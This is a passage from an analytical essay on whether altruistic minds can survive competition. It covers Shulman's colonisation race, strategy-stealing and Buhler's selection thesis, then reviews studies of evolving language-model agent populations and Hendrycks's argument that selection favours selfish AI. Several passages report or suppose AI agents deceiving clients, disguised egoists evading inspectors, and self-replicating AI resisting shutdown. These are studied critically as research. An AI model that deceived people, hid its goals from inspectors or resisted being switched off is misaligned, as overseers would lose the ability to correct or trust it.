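Shulman replied in 2012 by imagining a race between two neighbouring civilisations that start at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The "Locusts" value only their own expansion and devote all their resources to it. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

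Until then, the only extra thing their probes have to carry is a set of directives for the time after the race. Any self-copying probe needs an AI system and a huge store of astronomical and technical information, and Shulman guessed that the directives might add a billionth to this data. Data storage would be a small part of a probe's mass, so the directives might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts cover 10 billion light-years. The colony that spends half its resources on happiness would fall 170 million light-years behind over the same distance.

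A colonizer slower by one part in a trillion would fall 10 light-years behind after traveling 10 trillion light-years. That difference would eventually decide the competition if space were endless. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the competition would end long before the difference mattered. Shulman also expected error-correcting storage to preserve the instruction to give later.

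Early in the race, the Eudaimonians too would burn resources for speed, because arriving sooner would secure more stars for happy lives. As space filled up, extra speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

Hanson largely accepted this, agreeing that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. But the group would have to be patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and to use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis was too far behind the frontier to make much difference there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. That is hard for humans, though perhaps less so for a mind whose designers can program its patience.

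A commenter argued that altruists must also defend what they have claimed. If attackers can easily take an oasis, its owner has to put all its resources into weapons and has nothing left for welfare. The success of postponed altruism therefore depends partly on the balance of offence and defence between the stars. Even if defence were hard over very long periods, an altruist could use up its resources quickly. This might support fewer lives than drawing on a star's energy slowly, but it would leave less for attackers to steal.

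### Copying a rival's strategy

The same reasoning applies outside space travel. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) considers AI systems that don't share human goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later how to use it. For example, if one AI invests money to fund building paperclips, another can make the same investments for humans and give them the profits.

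Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with an argument from symmetry. Suppose AIs with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. We can think of the humans as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, each should end up with as much as the AIs, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

The argument works equally well for altruistic and selfish minds, except that some strategies consist of helping agents who share one's values, and a minority can't copy these from a majority. This may favour altruists even when egoists outnumber them, because each egoist wants resources for a different individual, while impartial altruists may all have the same aim.

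Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people also care about things other than the long-run future. If the AIs put all their resources into gaining influence while humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AIs' share rises from 1% to about 9%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. But an altruist that gives something away every year falls further behind every year, so his argument applies only to altruists that stop giving while they compete.

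Threats are harder for altruists to copy than other competitive strategies. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of them. Altruists who care about everyone in that world can't credibly make the same threat, even if they postpone giving.

### Rivals that want nothing else

In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete in the long run, Joe Carlsmith distinguished wasteful races from cases in which good values are themselves a disadvantage. In a wasteful race, two sides burn resources to claim stars first, although both would prefer to go slower and have more left at the end. A binding agreement would make both better off. Altruists can make such a deal even with a mind that wants only paperclips, because resources burned in the race can't be made into paperclips either.

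In Carlsmith's example, a "locust" might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It doesn't regard this as waste, so it has no reason to stop. An altruist that does the same gains territory but burns the resources it meant to give away later, while one that holds back may lose the next galaxy.

Shulman's race ends well if a probe can get close to its top speed with modest resources, but badly if each extra galaxy burnt makes it noticeably faster. The outcome also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that space conflict mostly favours defenders, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident some people are about warfare in space. Nobody has evidence that would settle either question.

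Moral constraints can also be a disadvantage. An altruist may refuse to lie, steal or exploit others, even to gain resources that would later help many more people. It may also act more slowly because it first considers what is right. A mind that cares only about total long-run welfare could set most of these constraints aside until the competition is over, but many people would not call the result good.

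An altruist can't postpone helping those who depend on it to survive. Biological humans need food and a habitable planet throughout the competition, and Christiano points out that a rival could threaten them with an engineered plague. As an extreme measure, he suggests that an AI could store its humans and revive them later. He thinks this would be workable, although most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary.

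Carlsmith admits that his argument has an unfair advantage because he can search all possible values for a rival that beats the altruist. Real competition might never produce a complete locust, but minds that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge, so selection could gradually push in that direction. He therefore favours some restraint on competition, even though restraint is dangerous too.

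### Harms that happen during the race

Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that the most powerful civilisations will tend to have values that suit expansion. Selection could act between civilisations or among the members of one, and Buhler expects selection among members to be much stronger unless a civilisation fixes its values early. Shulman's argument implies that both effects are limited, because agents with quite different goals can expand first.

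Buhler objects that postponing altruism works better for creating good things than for preventing bad ones. Suppose two groups both want to create happiness, but only the second also wants to prevent suffering. The fastest way to expand causes 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of happiness it eventually makes possible. The first group has no reason to change this plan, but the second has a reason to slow down if that would prevent some of the suffering. A mind can put off creating happiness for a million years, but not preventing suffering that happens today. Selection should therefore act most strongly against minds that care about preventing harm.

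The race itself could cause such harms. In the example above, all but one of a million seeds fail. If the software that steers them can suffer, an enormous number of minds might suffer for each new colony. Fuel and engines may leave a probe little room for computing, which would limit this harm but not rule it out. Altruists would also have reason to start working to prevent wars with other civilisations before meeting them.

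The timing of the caution also matters. If a civilisation spends a century planning before it launches anything, its front stays about 33 light-years behind where it would otherwise have been, although faster rivals can claim the stars in between. A civilisation whose colonies spend half their resources on welfare falls equally far behind in about 5,800 years and then keeps losing ground. Altruists who can settle the hard questions before they set out are therefore much better placed than those who need to take care at every stop.

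A commenter on Buhler's post noted that if even mildly expansionist civilisations can travel close to the speed of light, they will spread about as fast as the most aggressive ones. Another warned that if the most advanced technology can only be reached by creating minds that suffer, civilisations that refuse to create them will never reach it. Buhler is uncertain how strong the selection would be, and the argument so far includes no estimate of its strength.

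### Giving 1% a year or waiting

The effect of waiting is easier to calculate in an ordinary economy. Suppose three minds start with 1 unit of resources each and earn 10% a year. The first is selfish and reinvests everything. The second is an altruist that gives away 1% of its resources each year, so it grows by 9% a year. The third is an altruist that reinvests everything for now.

| Years | Selfish mind and waiting altruist each hold | Steady giver holds | Steady giver has given so far | Steady giver's share against the selfish mind alone |
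|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 48% |
| 50 | 117 | 74 | 8 | 39% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 5,529 | 614 | 29% |

After a century, the waiting altruist can give away 13,781 units. The steady giver's gifts and remaining resources total 6,143 units, less than half as much. After about 500 years, the steady giver would have 1% of the combined resources of itself and the selfish mind, while an altruist that was still waiting would have half in the same comparison.

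The comparison leaves out the risk that the waiting altruist never gets to give. A rival might destroy it, or its values might change. Let g be its yearly return and h the yearly chance that it loses everything it meant to give. If help is worth as much next year as it is now, waiting another year increases the expected gift when

(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1.

With an annual return of 10%, waiting does more good than giving now as long as the risk is below about 9% a year. If growth stops, any risk is a reason to give sooner, unless the altruist still needs its resources to hold its position. Small risks also add up. A lineage with a 1% chance each year of losing its concern for others has a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, but less than a 1% chance of keeping it for 500 years.

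Christiano concludes that selection favours patience rather than self-interest, just as patient investors end up with more of the wealth. He says this hasn't happened in nature because animals mostly follow drives instead of planning backwards from distant goals, and human parents can't reliably pass on their values. Minds that plan well and copy themselves exactly would have neither limitation. A commenter objected that minds with such stable long-term goals might be less efficient than rivals built in other ways, and so might not survive. Christiano allowed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that people would handle this well.

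As in the base case, a more capable selfish mind outgrows an altruist, even one that postpones all its giving.

### Does a waiting altruist still care?

A waiting altruist may help nobody for centuries, and nobody could tell it from an egoist by its behaviour. It can still be an altruist, because it gathers resources for the sake of others and will spend them on others when that does more good. But even while it waits, it can give help that takes almost nothing from it, such as sharing a cure it has already found with people who can't compete with it. A mind that withholds even this help is hard to call an altruist.

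Postponing altruism leaves those who need help now without it. At 10% annual growth, one unit of resources withheld today becomes 13,781 units in a century, so an altruist that counts everyone equally may let one being suffer now in order to help thousands of others later. The one who suffers gets nothing. An altruist that cares about particular people, or feels bound to help whoever is in front of it, can't accept this exchange and will fall behind one that can. Postponement therefore protects concern for total welfare over time much better than it protects the everyday kindness of someone who can't ignore suffering nearby.

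### Does the competition ever end?

On a frontier, competition can end in one place while it continues elsewhere. Altruists can therefore start giving before every galaxy has an owner, using resources that are too far behind the frontier to affect the competition.

Altruists behind the front may still find plenty of resources. Hanson's colonists take resources that support fast growth and leave those that support only slower growth mostly untouched. He notes that a second, slower wave with different preferences could follow and use what remains. A wave at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume that the first one covers. The colonists who spend half their resources on happiness travel at about 98% of the front's speed, so they could cover about 95% of that volume. However, selfish colonists could also form a second wave, and would then compete with the altruists for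 what was left.

Minds that share a planet compete for the same servers and energy every year, with no frontier moving away from them, so an altruist among them always has the same reason to put off giving. If that never changes, the altruist never gives, and those who need its help are no better off than if it had been selfish. It can start giving only if its property becomes secure or the competitors agree on limits.

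Such an agreement may be possible only for a time. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break away. Once growth slows, the fastest colonists can get beyond the reach of threats and rewards from home. Altruists who wait for competition to end might therefore wait until it is too late to end it by agreement.

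A long wait also puts the altruistic goal at risk. As long as the goal doesn't affect behaviour, selection neither removes nor preserves it, because a copy that has lost the goal competes just as well as one that still has it. Only the lineage's own error checks can then ensure that somebody still wants to give when the time comes.

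## What simulated populations of language-model agents show

Researchers can now run small versions of this competition with agents built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on human text. A short written instruction, called the system prompt, sets each agent's role. Researchers can create selection among the agents by copying the prompts or strategies of those that earn more.

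### A market that rewarded wrong answers by accident

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

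An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The simulation then selected one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent, and Claude created a replacement by varying the parent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan to exploit the market.

In one market, a wrong answer led to a fine of 500. In another, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a small piece of text) they produced. A third version had no payments and replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Each version ran ten times.

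| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents that gave wrong answers took over the second market, even though nothing in it rewarded wrong answers. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents survived longer if their prompts told them to skip their working (for example, "Silence is mandatory"), but without its working the model usually got the multiplication wrong. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

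The experiment didn't test altruism, but it shows how altruism could disappear without selection against caring itself. If considering other people's interests takes extra computation, a market that charges for computation may remove altruism. Altruism could also spread because it accompanies a profitable trait, as longer working may have done in the first market.

Accuracy also rose under random replacement, although with only ten runs this could be chance. Perhaps Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Without a random-replacement control, researchers can mistake the effects of the model's rewriting for the effects of selection.

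In an earlier experiment on giving by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), agents played a repeated donor game for ten generations. After each generation, the top half survived and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the experiment had no version without selection, so it is hard to say how much selection contributed to these results.

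### Moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave agents different moral types and let them compete for food. They used GPT-5-mini to run eight agents at a time in a text-based world, two of each type:

- Universal agents care about everyone, whatever their type.
- Reciprocal agents care only about those who show similar concern for others.
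- Kin-focused agents care about their families.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves.

Agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. They died if their health ran out or they reached a maximum age. Children inherited their parent's type without mutation. A type survived a run if at least one member was alive at step 80, so more than one type could survive the same run.

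| Setting | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, selfish agents survived least often overall, but they did worse than every other type only when types were hidden. They tied with reciprocal agents when food was plentiful, and did better than kin-focused agents when food or communication was scarce. These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that selection strongly disfavours selfish agents in every setting.

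When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and would compete for the same food. Kin-focused agents sometimes attacked selfish ones for similar reasons. In a population of eight, one death leaves noticeably more food for everyone else, so these attacks fit the earlier finding that small populations favour spite.

Universal agents survived every run with hidden types. Their behaviour was easy to interpret because they helped everyone, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for egoists and refused to work with them. Selfish agents revealed their type by acting aggressively. Agents' motives therefore didn't stay hidden for long, unlike in the models where partners never learn them.

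But this result comes from only four runs. If universal agents had a 50% chance of surviving, as in the runs with plentiful food, they would survive all four about 6% of the time. If selfish agents had a 25% chance, they would fail in all four about 32% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the experiment defines selfish agents as ones that have children but don't feed them, though newborns usually need food from a parent to survive. A digital lineage that cared only about its own growth would support its new copies, so it would be more like the kin-focused type. That type survived most often when food was plentiful, partly by accepting help from universal agents and spending its own surplus on its children. It also did best when Zhou and colleagues repeated this setting with two other models, leading in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5.

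### Strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In 2025, Richard Willis, Yali Du, Joel Leibo and Michael Luck asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in a Moran process, in which successful agents replace others one at a time. Cooperative strategies usually did well. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same method to four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

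Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three prompting styles. Each agent inherited an attitude, and in each match it used a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude. Each population had 12 agents, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. A run ended when one attitude had taken over the population, and every condition had 500 runs.

When cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression would be expected to take over in 67% of runs by chance alone, but it took over less often than that in all 12 combinations.

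Aggressive agents won more often in every combination with equal starting numbers when each move had a 10% chance of changing by mistake to the opposite one. With eight aggressive agents at the start, they won between 52% and 77% of runs.

The cooperative agents reciprocated cooperation rather than acting as unconditional altruists. Under the standard prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated in 99% of rounds with each other but only 30% with aggressive ones. Two cooperative agents earned 2.98 points each per round, while a cooperative and an aggressive agent earned about 1.89 each. Long matches strongly favor this kind of reciprocity. With the payoffs and match length used here, tit-for-tat outperforms constant defection in a large population once it makes up about 0.05% of that population.

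In another prompting style, the models criticised and revised their own strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies then earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61% under the standard prompt. When eight of the 12 agents started with aggressive strategies, those strategies took over in 59% of runs without mistakes, up from 12%.

But the revised aggressive strategies were also much more cooperative. Two of them earned 2.43 points each per round, whereas two of the original ones earned only 1.00. This fits the argument that a selfish mind that plans well will often cooperate in long relationships. It also means an "aggressive" type can win without making the population aggressive.

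### Hundreds of users who copy the successful

Retaliation is harder in a large anonymous group, because an agent can't withhold help from one free-rider without also hurting everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested such groups with three games:

- In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and everyone gets an equal share.
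- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that can run out if too many take too much.

Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies from prompts that specified either a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one.

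The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After four games, each user compared their payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and might copy that user's model and attitude. Selection was fairly weak. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a user who scored 0.1 below the other copied them 52.5% of the time. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and there were 100 runs for each game and group size.

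In the table, a welfare score of 0% means the lowest possible total payoff and 100% the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users, who can do very well together. If half of all users are collective, a player's three random partners will all be collective one time in eight, but 63 random partners will almost never all be collective.

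Users copied models as well as attitudes, so this experiment comes closest to a competition between unequal minds. In groups of 64, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of how it interprets "selfish". Gemini's selfish strategies, for example, would often cooperate. In the common resource game with groups of four, selfish users of Gemini made up 41% of the population, yet welfare was 91%.

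Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective users. It didn't always reduce welfare, partly because selection could also spread a model whose selfish strategies cooperated well.

### Agents that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether agents cooperate when they can read each other's code. They first asked several models to predict whether 239 human-written programs would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names.

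Even imperfect predictions could support cooperation. Suppose agents help only partners they judge to be cooperative, and they misjudge 12% of both cooperators and defectors. In a single donation game where helping gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the helper, these agents gain share once they make up about 8% of the population. FairBots, which rely on proofs instead of predictions, don't need this minimum share.

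In the main experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. In each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each pairing had ten runs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the result depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take their opponent's, the pure payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix.

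The agents never reproduced. The forecast depends on nine average payoffs for each game, and errors in these could change which types appear stable. Programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first stage, then relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and often resembled tit-for-tat.

### Survival pressure and deception

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a grid world where they had to consume a certain amount of food each turn to stay alive. He varied this amount to see how survival pressure affected trade.

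| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns before the game ended | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation is highest under medium pressure. But the game with an upkeep of 7 ended early because agents died, and it still had about twice as many trades per turn as the easiest games. Most levels were run only once, so the peak at an upkeep of 5 could also be luck. Trade benefits both sides, so these figures are weak evidence about altruism, and no strategy passed from one game to the next. They do illustrate how heavy pressure can end relationships before the agents have time to benefit from cooperating.

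In a separate run, agents needed little food but competed for reproductive partners. They made no attacks, compared with 76 in a run with the same upkeep and no reproduction. The two runs also differed in grid size and number of turns, so the kind of competition may not explain the whole difference.

Competition can also reward agents that deceive. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had information about its own abilities and limits, but the client could judge only the agents' statements. GPT-4o played the client and checked the bids for lies. The experiment ran each of six models three times under each type of guidance.

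When agents submitted one bid each, every model lied in at least 84% of sessions, even when its instructions didn't mention deception. After a session, an agent could analyse it and revise its own instructions. When Qwen3-Max had permission to deceive, one revision raised its success rate from 12% to 56%, and the model also lied more. Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones.

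They call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It would have to show that rare honest agents do worse in a population of deceivers, and it can't, because each agent revises only once. The result does suggest that agents can learn to deceive in a market where customers can't check their claims. Honest altruists would have trouble in such a market even if everyone wanted to hire them.

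### Why the findings conflict

The experiments differ in whether agents can respond to one particular partner or customers can detect bad work.

| Experiment | Can others respond to an agent's behaviour? | What did well |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | Yes, the market penalises errors | Accurate work |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | No, errors have no consequences | Short, mostly wrong answers |
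| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, agents know each other individually | Universal agents overall, kin-focused ones when food is plentiful |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Yes, for 1,000 rounds with one partner | Conditional cooperation |
| Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 | Only by changing behaviour towards the whole group | Selfishness |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, prisoner's dilemma | Yes, through code and past play | Cooperation or deception |
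| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Coin Game | Yes, through code and past play | Payoff maximisation |
| Ying and colleagues | Rivals can object, but the client can't verify claims | Deception |

Much of this fits the theory of reciprocity. GPT-5.4 Mini produced opposite results in two of the experiments, which used different payoffs, group sizes and relationship lengths. In pairs that played 1,000 rounds, its cooperative strategies took over in up to 70% of runs. In anonymous groups of 64 that played 20 rounds, its selfish strategies dominated two of the three games. The simulated market shows the effect of such conditions more clearly, because changing the payment rule was enough to make descendants of the same founding prompt either careful or careless.

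The Coin Game doesn't fit this pattern, because agents could respond to each other and cooperation still lost. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that good cooperative strategies are easy to program in the prisoner's dilemma but harder in a game that requires movement and planning. The models' training data also probably included a lot about tit-for-tat, so cooperation in familiar games may partly reflect what humans have written about those games. It could be weaker in situations nobody has written about.

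Human norms affect the results in other ways too. A prompt that asks for a selfish strategy produces whatever the model has learned to associate with selfishness, which may include quite a lot of cooperation. In all seven studies, the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, stayed fixed. Selection could act on prompts, attitudes and strategies, but it couldn't remove the model's underlying dispositions.

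Competition might have larger effects when it changes models' weights. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Batu El and James Zou (2025), who further trained models to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased. The study used training rather than selection among many reproducing agents, but AI developers routinely change models' weights, so values may shift further than experiments with fixed weights suggest.

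### A test with a genuine altruist and a more capable rival

None of these seven studies tests a genuine altruist against a more capable selfish rival. The universal agents of Zhou and colleagues come closest to genuine altruists, but they were instructed to care about everyone, and their rivals ran on the same model. Willis and colleagues let different models compete but didn't measure ability separately from attitude.

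A better experiment would use four types of agent, combining two values with two levels of ability. Researchers could train some agents to care about others, then check whether they still help when nobody is watching and helping can't earn a reward. They could vary ability by giving some agents more computing time, and measure its effect on solitary tasks where altruism makes no difference.

The agents would then earn money from work and spend it on copies of themselves. Altruists could also give to recipients outside the competition, who can never repay them. Suppose less able agents earn 10% a period, more able ones earn 15%, and altruists give away a fifth of their earnings. If all four types start with equal resources and nothing else affects growth, the base case predicts these shares after 50 periods:

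| Type | Growth per period | Share after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| More able, selfish | 15% | 70.5% |
| More able, altruistic | 12% | 18.8% |
| Less able, selfish | 10% | 7.6% |
| Less able, altruistic | 8% | 3.1% |

Comparing equally able types would show the effect of altruism, and comparing types with the same values would show the effect of ability. If altruists did better than the table predicts, researchers could find out why by changing one condition at a time, such as hiding the agents' motives, shortening relationships, preventing altruists from choosing each other as partners, or letting altruists postpone giving. A version that replaced agents at random would show how much values change without selection.

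The experiment would also need many more runs than most of these studies had. Researchers would need about 58 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 25% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. In the study of moral types, three of the four settings had four runs each.

Researchers should also test the surviving altruists again at the end, by giving them a private chance to help someone at a loss to themselves and a private chance to delete their concern for others. Some might have kept giving only because they were instructed to, and others might have learned to give only when it attracted customers.

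## Whether selection would act on artificial minds, and who could steer it

Researchers built selection into the simulations by writing rules for copying successful agents. Outside the laboratory, companies, governments and perhaps the minds themselves would decide which minds to copy. Whether altruists survive would then depend on what these decision-makers want and whether anyone can overrule them.

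### What natural selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differences in propagation: some variants leave more offspring than others.

These conditions don't require genes or living things, and AI systems already meet them to some degree. Models differ in ability and behaviour. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods. Customers adopt some models widely and abandon others.

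But Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet all three conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents, most genetic changes are small, and nobody plans them. AI companies copy ideas from their rivals, replace whole designs at once, and choose changes they expect to work. When a useful idea spreads to every company, it no longer helps one lineage outgrow the others.

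Uploads would fit the biological pattern better in one respect, because each copy inherits everything from a single original. Perfect copying would produce no new variation, but selection can act on existing variation. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. People also differ in how much they give away, and the base case needs only two types.

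### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His argument has four main premises:

1. Competition pushes people to hand control to AI. A company whose system has written good advertisements for a year will stop checking each one, and rivals that keep checking will fall behind.
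2. AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions, so traits that help them spread will become common even if no designer wanted them.
3. Selfish traits help them spread. An agent that avoids only getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.
4. The mechanisms that made humans kind to each other won't make AI agents kind to humans.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, as a cuckoo is.

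He supports the fourth premise by considering each mechanism. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Kin selection would favour AI agents that help agents similar to themselves, which humans are not. Selection between groups would favour AI-only groups once human members added nothing. Moral reasoning would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI agents act on them. For example, an AI that maximised pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same resources.

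Most of Hendrycks's argument is about how AI agents would treat humans. He allows that reciprocity and kinship could lead AI agents to cooperate with one another. If he is right, impartial altruists, who help those with nothing to offer in return, are therefore at greater risk than minds that help their partners or copies.

The third premise also has an exception. If others can see that an agent will never cheat, they offer it better terms, and these could be worth more than the profit from an occasional crime.

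### Breeding instead of wild selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but they think AI development looks more like domestication. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. That process meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when humans control their reproduction, and developers similarly control the reproduction of AI systems by deciding which ones to build, release and withdraw.

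A breeder doesn't have to be very good at this to protect altruists. In the base case, selfish minds grow by 10% a period and altruists by 8%. Suppose inspectors shut down a fraction d of the selfish minds each period and never shut down an altruist by mistake. The two types keep pace when

1.10 × (1 − d) = 1.08,

which gives d = 1.8%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about one selfish mind in 55 each period. If the selfish minds are more capable and grow by 15%, the figure rises to 6.1%, or about one in 16.

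However, inspection also selects for egoists that can hide. If inspectors catch 20% of openly selfish minds each period, that type shrinks by 12%. If they catch only 1% of disguised egoists, the disguised type still grows by 8.9% and displaces the altruists.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so this objection assumes what it needs to explain. They add that a Darwinian version would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding. The first reply is weak, because selection needs only a few selfish variants to start with, and training might produce those by accident. The second is better, since disguised egoists win only if inspectors keep missing them, and inspectors can improve their tests too.

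A more basic limit is that breeders may not want altruists, because buyers usually want systems that serve them. An AI that gave a fifth of its owner's profits to strangers would look defective, and its developer would fix or withdraw it. Domestication could thus eliminate impartial altruists along with egoists and leave minds that obey. Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people breed dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

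### Does market competition wear safety down?

Hendrycks expects competition to make developers accept systems that are less transparent and harder to control. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Regulation helped make safety profitable in both industries.

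These examples show that competition can reward safety, but they give less reason to expect it to reward altruism. Airline passengers choose their airline and risk dying if it crashes, so their choices punish careless companies. Animals and penniless people could benefit from an AI's altruism, but they don't choose which AI a company buys.

Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate in two ways. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators have to anticipate more kinds of failure, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich compare this lack of understanding to breeding before modern genetics, when growers sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes. They don't think either difference would favour selfishness in particular. But a selector can unintentionally reward the wrong thing, as in the simulated market where charging for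 tokens led to wrong answers.

### Minds that reproduce without a breeder

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous in the way that domesticated animals become feral when they regain control of their own reproduction. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, one should expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

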